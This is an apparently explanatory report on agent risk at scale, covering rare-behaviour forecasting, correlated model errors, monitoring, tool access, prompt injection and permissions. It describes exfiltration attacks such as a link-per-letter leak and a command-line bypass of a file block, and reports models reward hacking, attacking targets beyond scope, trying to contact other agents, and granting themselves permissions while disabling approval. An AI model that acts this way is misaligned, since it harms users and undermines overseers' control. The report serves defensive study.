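Developers can't run 30 million tests for every behaviour they worry about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A prompt that produces a harmless answer on one try may still produce a harmful one once in a thousand tries. The researchers estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they called its elicitation probability, and studied how the highest values grew as they added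 prompts.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted these constants to the ten highest values in a test and extended the curve.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it falls by a quarter at each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 3.9. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the worst prompt in a test of 1,000.

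The researchers tried this on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake for safety. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

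Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is often tiny. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for a key ingredient anywhere in them, and its average error was a factor of only about 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions that gave models a chance to seek power or avoid being shut down, although models may act differently when they have real tools.

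All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble those in use. Attackers change their approach after a refusal, and small changes in a task can greatly alter the rate. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that in AISI's simulated hacking contests, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade going online. A forecast based on the stricter rules would have been about 30 times too low for the looser ones.

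OpenAI's simulation reduces this problem by starting from real tasks, but replaying N tasks can't, on its own, measure events much rarer than one in N. The two approaches could be combined. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use and extrapolating from those, though their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

### An almost eightyfold difference between models

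Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that runs the same tests on models from many developers. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good mark without doing the task. In 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

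If a fleet met 10,000 such opportunities to cheat a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 80 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 6,280 times. Switching from Gemini to GPT would reduce cheating more than cutting the Gemini fleet to a tenth of its size. Twenty-five scenarios can't establish how often an agent will meet such an opportunity in ordinary work. Gray Swan believes this happens many times a day, so "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions" (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

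The tracker also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists attack success rates of 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to iAfrica, these are the rates within 15 attacks. Google's models include one of the worst performers on cheating and the best on prompt injection, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

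### Fifty copies with the same weakness

If an attack has a 5% chance of success, fifty independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. But fifty copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail at the same points. The table shows how that 92% changes when all fifty copies attack the same target and some targets are easier for the model than others, with the average success rate still at 5%.

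| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in fifty |
|---|---|
| 5% on every target | 92% |
| 10% on half of targets, 0% on the rest | 50% |
| 50% on a tenth of targets, 0% on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on a twentieth of targets, 0% on the rest | 5% |

The average number of successes is 2.5 in every row, but in the last row either all fifty copies succeed or none do, so the chance of at least one success is only 5%. An attacker can raise that chance considerably by sending the copies against fifty different targets, some of which are likely to be vulnerable.

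The same clustering is bad for a company that relies on one model. Fifty employees with different habits will rarely all make the same mistake on the same day, but fifty copies of the same model may. The average number of errors might be no higher than before, but backups and support staff that can handle two or three failures at a time may be unable to handle fifty.

Attackers look for such shared weaknesses. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded, causing more than 62,000 violations. One attack prompt worked 45% to 58% of the time on three Google models. Zou (2025) estimates in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

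Newer models resist attacks better. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But if one of those attacks works reliably, it will probably work on every copy with the same instructions and tools.

Using models from several companies gives limited protection against errors, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so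 did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern still holds, the best current models may be poor backups for each other.

Some of this agreement arises simply because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models agrees on a wrong answer with how often other models do on the same question. Its measure divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. A pair scores high only if the models often fail together and in the same way.

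Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. That share was about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, and it would be 75% if every firm used the same model in the same way. Part of the 20% is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason can't escape the mistake by applying to another firm.

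### When copies work as a team

Copies can also divide a single task, and experiments show large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents talking to each other as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

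| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Using a team instead of a single agent changed results by an average of −0.3%. Teams did well on financial research because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about who would do what. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse.

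From the agents' logs, the researchers estimated that errors spread 17.2 times as much as with a single agent when the agents worked separately, but only 4.4 times as much when a coordinator checked their work. These factors don't measure how often the whole task failed. In the crafting game, for instance, separate agents failed 83% of the time, slightly less than twice the single agent's 43%.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the software-repair and command-line results used only 20 tasks per combination. The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also matter for risk because an attacker with money to spend can give every copy a full budget.

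Larger teams need more coordination. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 32 can form 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the most efficient size. That is a strange definition of efficiency, because total tokens rose with every increase in team size. Someone who wants one finished application pays for the total, and tokens per agent don't measure whether the application works.

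These coordination losses do little to limit a mass attack. A thousand copies attacking a thousand companies don't need to exchange information. Even in the 2025 espionage campaign, which used AI agents against about 30 organisations, the agents could attack most targets separately. The need to coordinate is more likely to limit a single long campaign, where each step depends on what the agents have already found.

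Agents may also start to cooperate when nobody has asked them to. In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of sampled runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was under 4%, and the model arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. In another test, agents came across a message board with harmful instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% isn't a rate for normal use. The test does show how one compromised agent could cause others to fail, even if the agents' own errors were independent.

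### More alerts than people can read

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's work is a poor way to find rare events. If 0.063% of tasks contain a serious violation, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has a 47% chance of finding at least one. For an event that occurs once in 18,000 tasks, the same review has about a 5% chance.

An automated monitor can read everything, but people still have to deal with its alerts. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks received a flag at level 1 or 2, for problems such as overstating success. Ten million tasks would produce about 1.4 million of these flags, and reviewing them at five minutes each would keep 57 people busy for a year. One person could review the 6,300 or so level 3 flags in about 13 weeks. A company can therefore realistically review only the most serious flags.

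The rarer an event is, the larger the share of a monitor's alerts that are false. Suppose that one task in 100,000 contains a level-4 action, and that a monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other tasks. In ten million tasks, it would raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers who found nothing wrong in 99 out of 100 alerts might well stop reading them carefully. So far, OpenAI's level-4 alerts have all been false alarms or responses to artificial test cases.

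OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, whether the model is working for customers or for OpenAI's own staff. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace in Zero Energy, one copy would use nearly 400,000 tokens in the five minutes that a reviewer might spend on an alert. People can therefore stop a campaign in progress, but they can't approve every action of a large fleet without slowing the fleet to their own speed.

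Language models used as monitors can share the weaknesses of the agents they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company.

Testers can estimate how much a monitor misses by giving it cases they know to be bad. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing a cheating monitor this way, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 known cases and raises no false alarms, 34 flags suggest about 43 real events. This correction works only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. The known cases won't include types of misbehaviour that no tester has thought of.

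## How does access to tools change the risk?

When a monitor misses an error, the damage depends largely on which tools the agent had. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. A language model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as a file name or an email address. The scaffold then runs the tool, but it can block the call or ask a person first.

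*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. It separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. The last group grew from 27% to 65% of use over the period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, so some of these tools may never have run.

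For estimating harm, it helps to divide tools more finely, roughly in order of consequence.

| What the tool does | Example | What one mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Opens a web page | Little directly, but the page may contain an attacker's instructions |
| Writes reversibly | Edits a document that keeps old versions | Cost someone the time to undo it |
| Writes irreversibly | Deletes files that have no backup | Destroy something for good |
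| Runs arbitrary code | Enters commands at a command line | Anything the computer and its accounts allow, including all of the above |
| Communicates outside | Sends an email or requests a web address | Disclose data that nobody can take back |

The order is approximate. Chen and colleagues point out that a shell command combines many small steps, so a mistaken command affects more than a mistaken click, but that a click can also confirm a deletion.

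Most tool calls are harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 sampled calls by the company's customers appeared irreversible. This share is approximate because Claude classified each call individually, without seeing the rest of the customer's system.

### The same model with and without tools

A single tool can make an agent both more capable and more dangerous. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent running GPT-5.1 a task that needed only reading and writing files. With a command line also available, the agent completed the task in 7 of 10 runs and went beyond it in 4. With only the tools it needed, it completed the task in 6 of 10 runs and never went beyond it. The success rates differ by only one run, and the drop to zero was nearly guaranteed because any use of the command line counted as going beyond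 the task.

Testers also face a trade-off, because internet access makes a test more realistic but can let agents reach systems outside it. According to OpenAI, AISI gave agents live internet access in one hacking test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some of the agents then acted outside the test network.

Tools can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images on three sets of harmful requests, with and without tools. The rate of failing to refuse rose for every model when it had tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that followed the rules in text-only tests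 broke them once they had tools.

Telling a model about tools may be enough to weaken its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) tests how well a signal inside three models separates the two. In a Llama model, a random harmful request scored higher on this signal than a random harmless one 93% of the time in an ordinary chat, 89% with general instructions on using tools, and 74% with descriptions of specific tools. The extra length of the text did not explain the drop.

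*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone asked the model to use it. But in that study, the models still had substantial information about whether a request was harmful, though they turned it into a refusal less reliably. The two findings may be compatible, because *Tool Specifications Matter* used the same signal in every setting, and part of the drop may come from a change in how the model represents harm rather than a loss of information. Either way, a refusal rate measured in chat probably overstates how often the same model will refuse as an agent.

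### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content the model reads, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the user's request and the web page an agent is reading reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model can't reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

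Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Suppose an attacker emails an agent that manages someone's inbox, asking it to forward any password-reset emails and then delete them. If the agent complies, the attacker can take over the victim's accounts. Removing any one of the three properties prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

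Reviewing tools one at a time can miss this combination. A calendar reader and a web browser each look safe alone, but together they have all three properties, because the calendar contains private data and the browser brings in untrusted pages and can send data out as part of a web address.

Developers can also easily overlook a route through which data can leak. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Claude's chat product by Ayush Paul. To prevent leaks, Anthropic had barred Claude from opening web addresses it had made up, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. Each link Claude opened revealed another letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such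 links.

A model can also use a general-purpose tool to get around a limit on a narrower one. Google's programming product Antigravity blocked its file-reading tool from opening protected files. In another attack that Willison describes, Antigravity's Gemini model bypassed the block by printing a protected file from the command line.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

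- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If the job needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to destroy data instead of stealing it. An email agent could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without access to real data, or having a person approve each outgoing message.

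Meta also allows an agent to change permissions during a session. It can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any malicious instructions from the web would still be in the text the model reads, so the agent would also have to lose its ability to alter those systems.

The rule protects only against the worst effects of prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent that reads nothing untrusted may hold private data and delete files, so it can still wipe a database by mistake. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers the rule does not cover.

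### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked agents that wrote code, operated computers or called other tools. Gray Swan had held six rounds of its public competition by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Attackers try to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. The 1,810 attacks on OpenAI's models mentioned earlier came from two of the 2026 rounds.

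VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Willison describes a July test of three newer Claude models that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The models ran in auto mode, a setting in the programming agent Claude Code that replaces the user's approval of each action with an automated check.

| Models and setting | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
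| 13 models in the public competition | 272,000 attempts by 464 people in 41 scenarios | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 selected attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
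| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 720 attempts in 72 scenarios | 0% |

The 8.5% figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the success rate of a single attempt, while the 8.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, the GPT-6 Astra figure would equal about 0.6% per attempt. The attacks on GPT-6 Astra also came from a selected set, so the two rates aren't directly comparable even after this conversion.

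The Opus 4.6 results are the most useful for judging the effect of tools, because they compare the same model in different environments. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was often vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. Some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others, because the attempts were far from independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time, but 200 attempts did so only 78.6% of the time.

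It is encouraging that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If all the attempts were independent, it could be up to about 0.4%. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to the 72 scenarios, and attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software project whose setup instructions include downloading some files with an outside package before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the package steals the data.

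OpenAI's internal tests found an even lower attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of automated attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. However, OpenAI uses the same automated approach to train its models against such attacks, so attackers who try new methods may well succeed more often.

### Keeping to the task

An agent can also misuse a tool when no attacker is involved. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would exceed the permitted scope of a task when a tool made that easy. The test used very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every tool call, so the agent could not reach any real system.

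This test produced the figures from OpenAI's system card mentioned earlier. The model attacked outside targets in 12% of runs (60 of 499) when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 0.4% (2 of 500) when they more explicitly forbade it. The ambiguity of the original rules probably explains much of the 12%. But in a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, the model considered the limits in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

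The model also frequently raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. This explanation is of limited reassurance, however, because OpenAI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of scope. AISI is running further experiments on this.

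With only two cases in 500, the true rate under the clearer rules could be from about 0.05% to 1.4%. AISI chose hard challenges, so this isn't a rate for ordinary work. But the result shows that telling an agent not to use a tool is less reliable than removing the tool. An agent without internet access can't attack anything on the internet, however it interprets the rules.

### Recording what an agent can do

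Software companies keep a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, so they can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a similar record of what an AI agent can do. It lists each tool's source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier. It also covers the agent's model, instructions, memory and data, how far the agent can act without a person, which actions need approval, communication with other agents, and logs.

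Comparing the records of two releases can reveal a change that a benchmark would miss. In this hypothetical example, a customer-service agent keeps the same model:

| Field | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Customers' messages | Customers' messages |
| Private data | Customer records | Customer records |
| Tools | Search records, draft replies | Search records, draft replies, send email |
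| Approval | A person sends every reply | Only refunds need approval |
| Logs | All tool calls | All tool calls |

The agent's benchmark score might not change at all, but the second release completes the lethal trifecta.

Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logs. Their software found and correctly classified all 33. Each change altered a field that the software compares, so the result shows that the comparison works when the record is accurate, but the software can't detect a change that nobody declares.

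Agents can change tool access and permissions themselves. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. The model enabled every available action on the helper's chat, source-control and task-management connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. A record of permissions made before the task would no longer have been accurate.

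No direct evidence yet shows that these records predict harm. Dutta and Moharir did not compare them with incidents or live attacks. They calculated risk scores with two formulas, which ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time. Even perfect agreement between the formulas would not show that high-scoring agents cause more harm. A proper test would record the tool access of many deployed agents and then track which ones had incidents. The results for Opus 4.6 indirectly support the idea that these records predict harm, since attack success depended heavily on how the same model was deployed.

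### The cost of taking tools away

One objection to removing an agent's tools is that it leaves the agent safe but useless. This objection is strongest for programming agents, which may need to run commands, read other people's code and download packages. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, also reduces functionality, according to the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey. He says it is meant for people at elevated risk, not for everyone.

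Restricting an agent's access can have little effect on how often it completes its task when it doesn't need the access it loses. Besides the command-line test, Goel tested removing passwords and keys from the agent's surroundings and, separately, checking scripts before they ran. Across all three tests, the agent completed 27 of 30 runs without the restrictions and 26 of 30 with them. In the two further tests, secrets leaked in every run without the restrictions and in none with them.

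Goel also tried leaving the tools in place and filtering out malicious instructions. The agent still behaved unsafely in 5 of 10 runs, down from 9, but that difference could be due to chance. The filter added almost 54 minutes. These were small artificial tasks, and Goel notes that real deployments often need broader access.

Another option is to keep the tools but require approval. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with instructions on when to ask the user first, for example before a purchase. The instructions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and its rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra's transaction rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its leak rate stayed about the same (4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them), possibly because a purchase is easy to recognise as needing approval, while a leak can look like an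 ordinary message. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so the rates don't apply to normal use.

Approval also works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was promoting auto mode at the time, but the testers' low refusal rate still casts doubt on Meta's suggestion that a person can supervise an agent with all three dangerous properties.

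Replacing a broad tool with a narrow one often keeps the agent more useful than removing the broad tool altogether. For example, an agent that pays invoices could have a tool that pays only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount, instead of a web browser logged in to the company's bank. A hijacked agent could still pay the wrong supplier, but it couldn't send the money to the attacker.

Such limits protect a company from its own agents and from people who hijack them. They do little against a criminal who runs an agent on their own machines, because the criminal decides which tools the agent can use.

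## How do an agent's identity and permissions change the risk?

A tool can do only what the account it uses is permitted to do. If an email tool is connected to one employee's inbox, a hijacked agent can leak that employee's messages, but it can leak everyone's if the tool is connected to an administrator's account.

### Accounts, tokens and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds auditability, which lets others check that nobody has altered the credentials or claims.

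People usually authenticate with a password or a fingerprint. Software often uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Once a program has authenticated, it receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. The token can limit what the program may do and for how long.

Bearer tokens and API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs, work for anyone who has them, including a thief. An API key also often gives broad access to a service. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often leave these keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs.

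Delegation means giving someone else part of your authority. OAuth, the standard behind many requests to let an app see your calendar, lets the app act for you without learning your password. A well-designed token for an agent identifies both the person who delegated authority and the agent using it.

### Whose account does the agent use?

Companies can give an agent access in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name is on the log | How to withdraw access |
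|---|---|---|---|
| It borrows a user's account | Everything the user can reach | The user's, even for the agent's actions | Change the password and end open sessions, which also interrupts the user |
| It shares a service account | Everything that any task on the account needs | The service account's, often with no person named | Replace the account's key, which interrupts every agent that uses it |
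| It has its own identity and short-lived permissions | What the current task needs | The agent's and the user's | Disable that agent or let its permissions expire |

Letting an agent use a person's account is the quickest option to set up, and NIST says it is common. If the agent then deletes a file, the log attributes the deletion to the user. Giving each agent its own identity makes the log accurate but doesn't by itself limit the damage, because an agent with an administrator's permissions can still delete everything. Short-lived permissions do limit the damage, but they take the most work, and Goel notes that narrow tokens can complicate an agent's tasks.

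Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that companies are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity systems. That may well be true, but Microsoft sells identity products for agents, and a vendor's warnings and surveys are not good evidence of how common the problem is.

*New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), from the standards body OpenID Foundation, introduces a paper on how to authenticate and authorise agents while keeping them accountable. Existing standards work fairly well for one agent using several tools inside one company, but less well when an agent deals with other companies or passes work to other agents.

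*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing standards to agents within companies. It would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST plans to produce a practical guide, but so far it has published mainly the proposal, a summary of the comments and general advice.

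### The confused deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells a classic security failure. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write its usage statistics to a system folder that also held the billing file. A user who had no access to that file named it as the place to save the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it has more authority than its user and the user's request induces it to use that authority on the user's behalf. This can happen without anyone stealing a password or exploiting a software bug.

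A shared company agent can fail in the same way. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who can't open the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it may reveal the salaries. Goel points out that an attacker who takes over an employee's account can ask the agent for the same information.

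Suppose that 10 people in a company of 1,000 can open the salary database, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance of taking over any given account each year. If these takeovers are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 accounts is taken over within a year is about 1%. If all 1,000 employees can get the salaries through the agent, the chance that an attacker gains access to them rises to 63%. The database's list of permitted users still includes only the 10 people and the agent.

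One remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the user may do:

$$P_{\text{effective}}=P_{\text{user}}\cap P_{\text{agent}}.$$

The salary request then fails because the employee has no permission to open the database. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends this rule to a chain of agents, whose authority is limited to the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. The rule doesn't stop prompt injection when the user has broad access. If a personnel manager asks the agent to read an email with hidden instructions, the rule permits the theft because both the manager and the agent are allowed to open the salary database.

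The agent's software also needs to check the details of each action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. An agent allowed to issue refunds could therefore send one to any account number in the right format, unless the developer or the payment service adds a check.

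### Measuring the blast radius

The blast radius of an agent or credential is everything someone could read, change or destroy if it went wrong. No single number fully describes it, but a company can measure five quantities that affect it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | Share of granted permissions that the agent did not use in a given period | How much harm each permission could do |
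| Reach of one credential | Number of systems it opens, directly or through other credentials found there | How sensitive each system is |
| Credential lifetime | Time from issue to expiry | Whether a thief could renew it |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to withdraw access until the last system refuses it | How long the theft went unnoticed |
| Traceable actions | Share of actions that the log links to both an agent and a responsible person | Actions missing from the log |

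The last measure must count a log entry only if it includes both the agent's name and the person's. Otherwise, an agent using a borrowed account would score 100%, because every entry would include a person's name, even though nobody could tell which actions that person took.

Suppose an agent has 120 permissions and uses 9 of them in 90 days. The unused share is

$$1-\frac{9}{120}=92.5\%,$$

or 111 permissions. The company shouldn't necessarily remove them all. If the agent needs a permission about once a year, at random times, the chance that it goes unused for 90 days is $e^{-90/365}$, or 78%. The company could remove such permissions and grant them again when a task calls for them.

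The measure can also make an unnecessary permission look necessary. Goel's agent, for example, sometimes used a command line that its task didn't require. The count treats all permissions alike, so removing 110 rights to read public calendars would improve it far more than removing one right to delete backups.

Sometimes a company can't buy or build software with narrower permissions. *OAuthHub* (2026) compares the access that 62 apps from Google's marketplace had with the access they needed. For example, Slack's add-on for Google Drive could see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, but it only needed to create files and change how they were shared. *OAuthHub* partly blames Google's permissions, which are too coarse for apps to request only the data they need.

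Excess permissions are also common in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or about 10%, could take actions beyond what the user's task required.

### Permissions that outlast their use

A 90-day count also overlooks how long an agent keeps a permission after it has finished with it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by counting the unnecessary permissions at each step of a task. If $A_t$ is the set of permissions the agent holds at step $t$ and $P_t$ is the set it needs at that step, the total is

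$$\sum_t |A_t\setminus P_t|.$$

For example, an agent might have to read a file, change a setting and send a message, with a separate permission for each. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of 6 over the three steps. If it receives each permission when first needed but keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is 0.

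The difference between 6 and 3 comes entirely from permissions granted too early. Both arrangements leave the agent with the same permissions it no longer needs, because granting access only when the agent first needs it doesn't ensure that anyone revokes it afterwards.

Yu and colleagues also gave Qwen2 7B, a small and dated model, a simulated email task. After the agent sent the intended message, it received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three in which permissions expired after each step. The agent completed the required steps in every run. The design guaranteed that expiring permissions would block the second message, because the permissions each step needed were specified in advance. A real system would have to determine those permissions itself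 and would sometimes get them wrong.

### What one leaked token can reach

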